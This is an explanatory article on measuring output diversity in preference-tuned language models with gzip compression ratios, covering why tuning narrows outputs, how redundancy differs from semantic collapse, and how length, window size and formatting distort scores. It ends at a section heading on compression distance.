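# Compression-based measures of diversity in the outputs of preference-tuned language models

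## What must a measure of output diversity tell apart?

Compression-based diversity measures estimate how repetitive a collection of texts is from how much a file compressor, such as a zip program, can shrink it. A compressor stores a repeated passage once and points back to it afterwards, so ten near-copies of a paragraph take up little more room than one. The test takes little computation, and researchers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because models tuned on human preferences tend to give similar answers each time they get the same request.

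In the standard illustration, from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the largest group of answers compared time to a river. A compressor will detect this similarity if the river answers also share phrases, but it may miss it if each answer describes the river in different words. It will also detect similarity in answers that share an opening formula but then make quite different comparisons. Compression's value as a measure depends on whether it can tell these cases apart.

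### From one prompt to many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Two settings adjust the probabilities before the draw. Temperature, t, raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens and a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A response set is several outputs drawn in this way for one prompt.

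Sampling settings vary between studies. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, whereas Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Diversity scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, whatever the measure.

The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then put it through some or all of the following post-training stages.

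Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of demonstration answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if each prompt has only one demonstration, a perfect fit puts all the probability on that answer.

Preference tuning usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty, equal to a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the language model near its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same optimum but fits the language model to the annotators' choices without a separate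 reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the annotators with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

### Why tuning concentrates probability

For RLHF and DPO the optimum has a known form. If π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before preference tuning and r(y) is its reward, the best possible tuned model has

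π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Small gaps in reward grow exponentially when β is small. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider two answers, where 80% of raters prefer one and 20% the other, giving odds of 4 to 1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula raises those odds to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.1 they become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 make the odds even more extreme.

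The arithmetic is the same whether the two answers are political views, synonyms, or anything else. Slocum and colleagues use synonyms as an example and expect the tuned model to settle on one word nearly always. That is a little too strong, because an exact tie among raters leaves the starting odds unchanged. But a slight preference is enough to turn a 55–45 split into roughly 88–12 at β = 0.1 and near-certainty at β = 0.01. Preference tuning can therefore standardise a model's phrasing, its opinions, or both, and knowing that a model has been tuned this way does not tell us which.

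Real training moves in the predicted direction but stops short of the optimum. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. More training with SFT, RLHF or DPO made that side more dominant in answers to neutral prompts. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), RLVR also narrows outputs, reducing the number of different answers a model gives even on questions where every answer so far has been wrong. Removing bad answers explains some narrowing, but it can hardly explain the narrowing on those questions.

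Preference data may also reduce diversity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. In their model, the reward is true quality plus a bonus, α · log π_ref(y), that is higher for text more likely under the base model. Substituting this reward into the formula above raises each answer's starting probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α/β is 4 and two answers are equally good, one that began twice as likely as the other ends up 32 times as likely.

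The evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one with the higher probability under a base model. The fitted size of this bonus, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The bonus looks real, but equally correct responses may not be equally clear, so part of α may be a fair reward for better writing.

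### An early dispute about RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies, from 2021 and 2022, that had found less varied outputs after RLHF in specific settings. But a case that helped to popularise the idea that RLHF reduces diversity involved a model trained without it. In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it gave nearly the same reply each time to odd questions, and that it strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An older base model spread its probability far more evenly. The users blamed RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and top-rated model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not share this strong bias towards 97.

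That did not rule out RLHF as a cause of lost diversity either, because the follow-up tests mainly measured how widely probability was spread over the next token. Critics objected that this spread can stay wide even when whole texts all reach the same outcome. Their example was a model that OpenAI researchers had over-optimised for positive sentiment. Its stories developed in different ways but ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured next-token and whole-output diversity separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

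Controlled comparisons have since replaced the anecdotes. Kirk and colleagues found less varied outputs after RLHF than after SFT, while Karouzos and colleagues found that which training stage reduces diversity most depends on the training data. Whether RLHF alone causes the loss is now mostly of historical interest, but the objection about wedding parties still matters because it applies to any measure based only on the surface of text.

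### Where repetition can occur

Repetition can occur inside one response, among the responses to one prompt, or across prompts.

Repetition within a single response can be detected from that response alone. It ranges from looping, where the same sentence repeats until the text ends, to a more gradual form. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes this form as a gradual loss of diversity.

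Repetition among responses to one prompt is visible only in a response set. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO-tuned model kept naming the doctor Amelia, which is unremarkable in any single story. A response set may also pool responses from several models, and these can repeat each other too. Jiang and colleagues report that two Qwen models returned an identical motto for a self-help page.

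The same material turns up in answers to different prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern with the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Kirk and colleagues used the same set of scores to measure repetition both within and across prompts. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each group of 16 and averaged the results. For across-input diversity, they took one output from each prompt and scored the pool. RLHF lowered the per-input scores substantially and the across-input scores less.

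Mixing variety within responses with variety between them can hide a narrowing. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, separates variation between responses from the case where every response lists several perspectives. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 time-metaphor responses from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, which is about as much variety as six equally common comparisons would give. But 132 responses offered several metaphors instead of committing to one, and among the 617 that did commit, the effective number fell to 1.9. Compressing a set of responses as a single file has the same problem, because repetition and variety within responses affect the score as well as repetition and variety between them.

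A set of responses also reflects only the prompt that produced it. A model might favour one view under a neutral prompt and still argue the opposite view when asked. Dierking and colleagues treat balance under a neutral prompt and the ability to argue either view on request as separate properties, although one-sided training eventually damaged both in their experiments.

### Redundancy and collapse

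Redundancy is the repetition of strings or patterns in text, regardless of meaning. Collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few distinct meanings, ideas or solutions, even if the wording varies. Many papers use "mode collapse", a term borrowed from work on image generators, for either one.

"Model collapse" is a different problem, in which developers train models on text generated by earlier models, and the models degrade as rare kinds of content gradually disappear. Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers without this cycle. The names are easy to confuse, and the research group EleutherAI lists the fine-tuning study described above as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*.

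Redundancy and collapse can occur together or separately. The table shows the four combinations, with invented answers to the prompt "write a metaphor about time".

| | Wording repeats | Wording varies |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning repeats | Redundancy and collapse: "Time is a river that carries us all." "Time is a river that carries us away." "Time is a river that carries us onward." | Collapse without redundancy: "Time is a river that carries us all." "The hours flow downstream and take everyone along." "We drift on a current of years." |
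| Meaning varies | Redundancy without collapse: "Time is a thief that robs us all." "Time is a teacher that tests us all." "Time is a tailor that alters us all." | Neither: "Every birthday, a burglar slips out by the back door." "The years set the exam first and give the lesson afterwards." "Decades take us in at one seam and let us out at another." |

The top row presents a single idea twice, once in a shared template and once in separate wordings. The bottom row does the same with three ideas.

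In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure diversity by the probability that two independent answers to one prompt coincide, which is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of answers. Suppose that ten responses consist of eight river metaphors, one thief and one candle, all in different words. If we count different strings, each has a share of 0.1, so the sum is 0.1 and there are ten effective answers. If we count different ideas instead, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.66 and there are about 1.5 effective answers. The result depends on what counts as coinciding, so Skobelev and colleagues also allow a similarity score between 0 and 1 to replace an exact match.

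Choosing that score is hard, because a river that carries people along and a river that wears down stone might be one idea or two. Embeddings, the vectors that neural networks assign to texts, don't make the choice easy either. Two texts about time, in the same register and of similar length, get similar embeddings even when one features a river and the other a thief. Jiang and colleagues reported that the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8.

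A measure of diversity also needs a baseline. River metaphors appeared in 80.5% of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, which is concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has a reliable sample of human answers to the same prompt. Skobelev and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with a known target, such as survey responses or human-written programs. Collapse is common after tuning but not inevitable, since they found some models too varied relative to the target and others too uniform.

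A useful measure of output diversity must distinguish different ideas in a shared template from one idea in many wordings. These are the two cells of the table where only meaning or only wording varies, and they are the hard cases for a compression measure. If it scores the thief, teacher and tailor answers as the less diverse set, it has measured redundancy rather than collapse. Measuring redundancy may be enough for somebody cleaning a dataset.

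Random text is a fifth case. Strings such as "qv lamp zoru 7tk" and "wexal bip 40 drun" share no wording and carry no meaning, so a measure of diversity based only on lack of repetition would rank them above every cell in the table. Tuned models can produce similar text. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of their DPO-tuned model to 1.4, one of the doctor stories broke down partway through into non-words and fragments of code, which would improve a score based only on incompressibility.

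## How does a file compressor score a set of texts, and what distorts the score?

Most studies that score model outputs by compression use gzip. It works on bytes, without a built-in vocabulary or grammar. In plain English text, each letter, space and punctuation mark takes up one byte. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to an earlier occurrence, then gives short codes to frequent symbols, a method Deutsch (1996) describes in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*.

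### Back-references and short codes

Gzip moves through a text from left to right. At each position it searches the previous 32,768 bytes for the longest string that matches the bytes ahead. If it finds a match of at least three bytes, it writes a pointer, which gives the match's length (at most 258 bytes) and its distance back in the text. To unpack the file, a program goes back that distance and copies that many bytes. If gzip finds no match, it writes the next byte unchanged, which Deutsch calls a literal.

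*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) contains this repetitive excerpt from a text that a language model wrote in the persona of a child: "The grass gets eaten by the bunny. The bunny gets eaten by the fox." Gzip divides it as follows.

| Step | Text | What gzip writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The grass gets eaten by t" | 25 literals |
| 2 | "he " | pointer: copy 3 bytes from 24 bytes back |
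| 3 | "bunny. T" | 8 literals |
| 4 | "he bunny" | pointer: copy 8 bytes from 11 bytes back |
| 5 | " gets eaten by the " | pointer: copy 19 bytes from 35 bytes back |
| 6 | "fox." | 4 literals |

Step 2 copies only "he " because the capital T at the start is a different byte from the small t. At the end of step 3, gzip could have copied the four bytes "The " from the opening, but it writes the T as a literal because an eight-byte match begins one byte later. The 67 bytes become 37 literals and three pointers. Matches depend on spelling, so gzip finds hardly anything to copy in the differently worded river metaphors from the previous section.

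The second stage, Huffman coding, gives frequent symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. In one of Deutsch's examples, the symbols A, B, C and D get the codes 10, 0, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can detect where each one ends. If half of a text is B, a quarter is A and an eighth each is C and D, the codes average 1.75 bits per symbol, against 2 bits for codes of equal length. Gzip uses one set of codes for literals and match lengths and another for distances. It can fit both sets to the data and store them in the file, or use standard codes that take up no space there.

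For the bunny text, the standard set of codes produces a smaller file. Each literal takes 8 bits, the three pointers take 15, 14 and 18 bits, and the markers at the start and end of the data take 10. The total is 353 bits, which fills 45 bytes. Gzip then adds a 10-byte header and an 8-byte trailer, which Deutsch (1996) describes in *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*. The resulting file is 63 bytes, hardly smaller than the original 67, although gzip copied 30 of those bytes from earlier text. In longer files, the fixed overhead matters less, and codes fitted to the data start to save more space than their description adds. English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, according to Deutsch.

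### The compression ratio and its part-of-speech version

To score a set of texts D, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all of them into one string and compress it. The compression ratio is

CR(D) = size of the joined text / compressed size of the joined text.

A higher CR means more redundancy. The bunny text has a CR of 67/63, or 1.06.

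Shaib and colleagues also compute CR-POS, the compression ratio of the texts after a program has replaced every word with one of 36 standard part-of-speech tags. "Time is a thief that robs us all" becomes NN VBZ DT NN WDT VBZ PRP DT, where NN is a noun and VBZ is a third-person singular verb. CR-POS can therefore detect a repeated sentence pattern even when every word has changed.

This makes CR-POS a poor guide to meaning. The thief, teacher and tailor metaphors from the previous section all produce the same string of tags, so CR-POS treats them as identical sentences. The templated river metaphors end in "all", "away" and "onward", which don't all get the same tag. If the tagger makes no mistakes, CR-POS rates these three versions of one idea as slightly more diverse than the three separate ideas.

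CR-POS and CR are not on a common scale. CR-POS is much higher because 36 part-of-speech tags allow far less variety than the English vocabulary. For news text, CR-POS is typically between 5 and 6, while CR is between 2 and 3.

Some papers compute the compression ratio (CR) by dividing the original size by the compressed size, and others do the reverse. Shaib and colleagues put the original size on top in their formula and results, although the sentence introducing the formula describes the inverse. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) also puts the original size on top. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) divides the compressed size by the original and still calls the result a compression ratio, so its higher values mean less redundancy. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) reports the compressed size as a percentage of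 the original and calls it diversity. Its figure of 37.79% for English Wikipedia corresponds to a CR of about 2.65 with the original size on top.

Confusing which size is on top of the ratio can reverse a finding. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* divides compressed size by original size and gives ratios of 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, which means the machine text was less repetitive. A reader who expects the original size on top would conclude the opposite. The equivalent CRs are about 1.85 for human text and 1.70 for machine text. A ratio clearly below 1 is a reliable sign that the compressed size is on top, since gzip almost never makes a text larger unless the text is very short.

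### Repetition between responses

Compressing a set of responses as a single file gives a score that combines repetition within responses and repetition between them. In gzip, this happens because a pointer can refer to earlier text in the same response or in a different one.

The solution is to compress each response separately as well. Write C(x) for the compressed size of a text x in bytes. In a file of its own, response i can refer only to itself, so C(xᵢ) reflects only the repetition inside it. In the joined file, the same response adds

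Δᵢ = C(x₁…xᵢ) − C(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

and can refer to the responses before it. The difference C(xᵢ) − Δᵢ is the number of bytes that gzip saves on response i because of the earlier ones. Adding up these differences for all n responses gives the total saving S. The Δ terms add up to the size of the joined file, so

S = C(x₁) + C(x₂) + … + C(xₙ) − C(x₁x₂…xₙ).

For two texts, this is the same shared part, C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), that Tieman and Markou (2026) use in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Hadad and colleagues apply the increment within a single document, measuring how many compressed bytes the second half adds to the first per byte of original text. This indicates how much the document repeats itself.

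S can be positive even when the responses don't resemble each other. Each separate file has 18 bytes of header and trailer, and so does the joined file, so joining ten responses saves 162 bytes even if they have nothing in common. Separate files may also each store their own Huffman codes, and any two English texts share strings such as " the " and "ing ". S should therefore be compared with a baseline, S₀, which is the saving for an equal number of unrelated texts of the same lengths. The next table uses assumed sizes to show the arithmetic for sets of ten 1,000-byte responses.

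| Set (assumed sizes) | Sum of separate sizes | Joined size | CR | S | S − S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response repeats itself; little in common | 4,000 | 3,400 | 2.94 | 600 | 100 |
| Each response is varied; much shared wording | 5,500 | 3,400 | 2.94 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| Unrelated texts (baseline) | 5,500 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 500 | 0 |

The top two sets have the same CR, but gzip saves sixteen times as much between responses in the second, after subtracting the baseline.

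The meaning of S − S₀ depends on the unrelated texts chosen for the baseline. If they are the same model's answers to ten other prompts, the baseline includes the model's habitual phrases, and subtracting it leaves only the similarity that comes from the shared prompt. If they are human texts, the model's habitual phrases still count in the result. Testing whether a model sounds the same across prompts therefore requires human texts, though these are harder to match in length and subject.

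Tieman and Markou, who compare models in pairs, use shuffled text instead. They randomly rearrange the bytes of every response 20 times, which destroys the words but preserves the response's length and character counts. For each prompt, they then fit a straight line that predicts the real distances between models from the distances between the shuffled texts, and keep the residuals, the part of each distance that the line does not predict. This removes the effects of length and character frequency without extra texts. But because the residuals always average zero across the pairs, they can rank pairs of models by similarity but cannot show whether all the models have become more alike.

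### CR against eight other scores

Shaib and colleagues compared CR with eight other diversity scores. They asked six instruction-tuned models to summarise 500 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The models were Llama-2, GPT-4, Flan-T5, StableLM, Mistral and StableBeluga, all now outdated, so their scores are mainly useful as evidence about the measures. For comparison, they also scored the articles, the first three sentences of each article and summaries written by journalists. Each model wrote one summary per article, so the study measured repetition across prompts, not within sets of responses to the same prompt.

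Apart from CR-POS, the other scores fall into three groups. Several compare the number of distinct words, or distinct sequences of up to four words, with the total. Self-repetition counts how often four-word sequences from one summary appear in the others. The rest compare pairs of summaries. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words they have in common, Self-BLEU uses overlapping word sequences, and BERTScore uses embeddings.

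CR correlated moderately to strongly with the scores based on word sequences, and only Self-BLEU and BERTScore correlated weakly with it. Shaib and colleagues conclude that CR captures what the slower word-sequence scores measure. They are probably right, but the correlations overstate the agreement because most of the scores also correlate with the total number of words. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation with length is 0.87 for CR, 0.81 for distinct word sequences and 0.90 for self-repetition. With only a handful of text sources, measures that all depend on length will agree to some extent whatever else they measure. Self-BLEU, which correlates only weakly with CR, has a correlation of just 0.24 with length.

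BERTScore was the only one of the nine scores meant to reflect meaning, and it showed no difference between human and model text. Its values ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 on CNN/DailyMail. Shaib and colleagues reasonably advise against reporting it, but without it, CR has been validated only against other measures of wording.

CR-POS detected the most differences between human and model writing. Five of the six models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles are more repetitive than the full articles by CR-POS, compared with only StableLM's by CR. This is despite the articles being at least three times as long, which should raise their scores. Llama-2 produced the part-of-speech sequence shared by "England striker Andy Cole has warned" and "American conductor Marin Alsop has become" in 42 of 500 cases, and StableLM used the pattern of "The article discusses the recent debate" 84 times. News style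 encourages formulas like these, so the result may not extend to other kinds of writing.

The clearest advantage of the compression ratio (CR) is speed, because gzip reads the text once. Scores that compare every pair of texts need about 125,000 comparisons for 500 texts and 1.25 billion for 50,000. Shaib and colleagues estimated that these pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for a dataset of roughly 50,000 instructions.

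They also applied the scores to essays that people had written alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT, GPT-3's preference-tuned successor. CR was 2.901 for the essays written alone, 2.940 with GPT-3 and 3.064 with InstructGPT. CR-POS rose in the same order (5.314, 5.371 and 5.462), as did self-repetition, Self-BLEU and BERTScore. Average lengths were 375, 372 and 370 words, so length cannot explain the increase. The effect is small. For the same amount of original text, the InstructGPT essays would take up about 5% less compressed space than the solo essays, and the GPT-3 essays about 1% less. Each CR is a single number for a whole pool, without an error range, so the GPT-3 difference in particular could be chance. The InstructGPT difference is more convincing, but those essays were written by people who could accept or reject the model's suggestions.

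The last comparisons were between datasets of instructions for training models. Unnatural Instructions, which is mostly machine-made, had a CR of 4.191, far above the 2.675 of the human-written Super-NaturalInstructions. Unnatural Instructions had reported the opposite ranking using BERTScore on pairs of instructions, with more similarity in Super-NaturalInstructions. Either the machine-made instructions repeat wording while differing in content, or BERTScore was as insensitive here as it was on the summaries.

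Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting CR, CR-POS, self-repetition and Self-BLEU together, always with the length of the texts. The published version by Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025) keeps this combination and adds a website where users can look through the repeated templates. The website may be as useful as the scores, since a CR of 2.7 does not show which phrases caused it.

### Longer texts look more repetitive

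CR rises with length because gzip has more earlier text to copy from and the file's fixed overhead makes up a smaller share of its size. Vocabulary also grows more slowly than text, so the share of repeated words goes up. Very short samples therefore look diverse whatever they contain. The worked example on the PyPI page for Shaib and colleagues' software, a few short texts about everyday activities, has a CR of only 1.641.

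To remove the effect, Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest one. The next table gives CR before and after truncation.

| Source | CNN/DailyMail: mean words | CR, full | CR, cut | XSum: mean words | CR, full | CR, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 | 310 | 2.511 | 2.162 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 | 56 | 2.316 | 2.179 |
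| Journalists' summary | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 | 21 | 2.276 | 2.230 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 | 109 | 2.745 | 2.342 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 2.320 | 95 | 2.531 | 2.308 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 2.96 (doubtful) | 102 | 2.634 | 2.345 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 2.288 | 88 | 2.461 | 2.210 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 2.453 | 2.288 | 21 | 2.666 | 2.490 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 | 62 | 2.394 | 2.213 |

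Cutting the texts reverses some comparisons. The full CNN/DailyMail articles look much more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries before cutting, with a CR of 2.615 against 2.361, but score slightly lower afterwards, at 2.268 against 2.287. On XSum, GPT-4's summaries start out more repetitive than the journalists' and end up marginally less so. Flan-T5's XSum summaries are as short as the journalists' but have a higher CR than the full articles. They remain the most repetitive after cutting, so length doesn't explain their redundancy.

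The Llama-2 figure of 2.96 is almost certainly a misprint. The other seventeen values in the table all fall when the texts are cut, while this one rises by 0.4, and no other score for cut texts from CNN/DailyMail exceeds 2.4. A real increase is possible, because openings can be more formulaic than what follows, but then Llama-2's other scores should stand out too, and they don't. After cutting, its CR-POS is 5.627 against StableLM's 5.537, and its self-repetition is 2.847 against 2.884. The most likely explanation is a missing digit, as in 2.296 or 2.396. Shaib and colleagues state that CR ranks Llama-2 and StableLM as the two least diverse models on these articles, which would be true with 2.396 but false with 2.296, because that is below Mistral's 2.320.

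One figure for the instruction datasets also looks wrong. After Shaib and colleagues equalised sizes and lengths, Super-NaturalInstructions had a CR-POS of 1.844, lower than its CR of 2.458. Part-of-speech tags should compress better than words, and every other CR-POS in that comparison exceeds 5. The dataset's self-repetition score was 4.859, and swapping it with the CR-POS would bring both into line with the rest. The researchers noticed the odd CR-POS but had no convincing explanation for it.

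Cutting texts also has drawbacks. It removes any repetition near the end of a text, such as StableLM's "The article concludes by stating", which appears in 14 of 500 summaries. Adding a model with shorter outputs means recalculating every score. Cutting can also make text look more repetitive. When Shaib and colleagues cut the instructions and reduced each dataset to the size of the smallest, the CR of Unnatural Instructions rose from 4.191 to 6.036. For uncut texts, they suggest drawing a conclusion only when the shorter set has the higher CR. This rule needs no extra work but leaves many comparisons undecided.

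Hadad and colleagues matched lengths by keeping only documents of 466 to 489 words, which preserved complete texts but discarded many of them. They also scored growing portions of each document, starting with the first sentence and adding one at a time. After about 20 sentences, the model-written texts kept becoming more compressible, while the human texts levelled off. The difference between human and model text therefore depends on text length, and matching at a single length measures it only at that length. Researchers face the same problem when they compute code lengths with a language model instead of gzip.

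### The number and order of responses, and the window

Adding responses raises CR even if they are no more alike than before. Suppose that each response has 1,000 bytes, that the first compresses to 500, and that each later one adds only 100 because it resembles the first. For n responses,

CR = 1,000n / (500 + 100(n − 1)).

With these assumed sizes, CR is 3.3 for two responses, 8.0 for 16 and 9.3 for 50, and it approaches 10 as the number of responses grows. The studies in the previous section that drew 16 and 50 answers per prompt would therefore get different CRs from equally repetitive models. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the same number of responses for every model. If one set is larger, they can draw several random subsets from it and average their CRs, since a single subset may be unusually varied or repetitive.

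Sets of texts can end up different sizes without anyone intending it. Nair and Wang grouped models' arguments by the value they appealed to, such as honesty or privacy, and used the compression ratio (CR) of each group to measure its diversity. Values that come up more often have larger groups, so differences in CR between values may partly reflect group size.

The 32 KB window limits this growth, because gzip cannot copy anything from further back. At about six bytes per English word, including the space, the window holds some 5,500 words. Shaib and colleagues' 500 Llama-2 summaries come to roughly 320 KB, so gzip could compare each summary only with the 50 or so before it, and each full article only with about twelve. CR for a large pool therefore measures repetition among nearby texts, and the window holds more of them when they are short.

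An account on Digital Humanities Now describes an extreme case, in which somebody compared decades of text using gzip and the normalised compression distance. This distance should be near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones, but a decade with about 39,000 words scored 0.97 when compared with itself. This happened because, by the time gzip reached the second copy, the matching passage in the first was far outside the window. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005) had described the problem in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*. They studied several compressors, including gzip, and warned that the size of the texts skews the result unless they fit within the compressor's window.

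Because gzip's window is limited, the order of the responses also affects the score. Suppose a researcher has 16 answers of 100 words to each of 500 prompts. If the file groups the answers by prompt, all 16 lie within about 10 KB and gzip can find whatever they share. If the file lists one answer to every prompt, then a second answer to every prompt, and so on, two answers to the same prompt are about 300 KB apart. Gzip then misses whatever only answers to the same prompt share, and the same 8,000 answers look more diverse. Order has smaller effects even within the window, because it determines which matches gzip finds first and how far back its pointers reach. Averaging the score over several random orders deals with these smaller effects and takes little computation.

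The simplest way to keep response sets within the 32 KB window is to compress the answers to each prompt separately and average the ratios. Each file must then stay under 32 KB, which allows about 340 words per answer for 16 answers but only about 110 for 50. Longer answers require either fewer samples or comparison in pairs, and 50 answers make 1,225 pairs. Another compressor may have a longer memory. Tieman and Markou used PPMd, which predicts each byte from the ones before it. But CRs from different compressors are not comparable, so switching compressors means rescoring every text.

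### Formatting

Gzip treats bullet points and line breaks like any other bytes. A model that answers in lists with bold headings may therefore have a higher CR than one that writes plain paragraphs, even if its sentences are more varied. Human text has similar problems. Shaib and colleagues warn that their news articles, which came from the web, may contain repeated advertisements, page layout and HTML.

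Their results include an accidental test of how much such details matter. After cutting, "article" and "first three sentences" should be identical, because both are the article's opening at the same length. Yet their CRs differ by 0.006 on CNN/DailyMail and by 0.017 on XSum, presumably because of spacing or some other difference in preparation. GPT-4's cut summaries of CNN/DailyMail differ from the articles' first three sentences by 0.013, which is less than the XSum difference.

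CR is also hard to compare across languages. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte but a Cyrillic letter takes two, and the first is nearly always one of two values. Gzip removes much of this regularity, so Russian text can have a higher CR than English even if it is no more repetitive.

Before comparing posts on two social platforms, Hadad and colleagues removed web addresses, emojis and markup and standardised the spacing. This makes the wording easier to compare but discards information. If a tuned model answers every question with a bold heading and five bullet points, readers will notice the sameness, but the compression ratio of the cleaned text won't reflect it. Scoring the text before and after cleaning shows how much of the redundancy comes from layout.

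## What is the normalised compression distance, and what does its theory guarantee?

The saving S from the previous section is measured in bytes, so two long texts can have a larger S than two short ones that are far more alike. The normalised compression distance (NCD) corrects for length by dividing S by the compressed size of the larger text and subtracting the result from 1. It is near 0 for near-copies and near 1 for unrelated texts. Unlike the compression ratio, NCD has a body of theory behind it, but the strongest theorems are about an ideal compressor that nobody can build, and only some of them apply to gzip.

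### The shortest program

The theory starts from the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a million random letters almost certainly have no description much shorter than a plain listing. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, since a program can include an interpreter for another language. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025).

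No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

A compressor can still give an upper limit on K(x). A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original text, so K(x) cannot exceed their combined size. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2018), in *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity*, describe better compressors as approaching K from above. The limit from gzip can be far above K. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, while the best program in a long-running contest reaches about 97 MB with its own size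 included. The true complexity of that text may be lower still.

High complexity does not mean rich content. Bédard describes what algorithmic complexity offers as "Quantification, not qualification". There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Nearly all strings are therefore gibberish with close to maximal complexity. A page of random characters has a higher K than a page of Tolstoy.

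Moshe Koppel proposed sophistication in the 1980s to try to separate structure from noise. It splits a shortest description of a string into a part that captures the string's regularities and a part that picks out this string from all others with the same regularities, and counts only the length of the first part. A random string has almost no sophistication, because "any string of this length" covers its regularities, and a million repetitions of "ab" have almost none because the rule is so short. Sophistication is uncomputable too, and the size of a gzip file does not separate the two parts. Even a computable version would not count ideas, since regular spelling and grammar are also structure.

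### From complexity to distance

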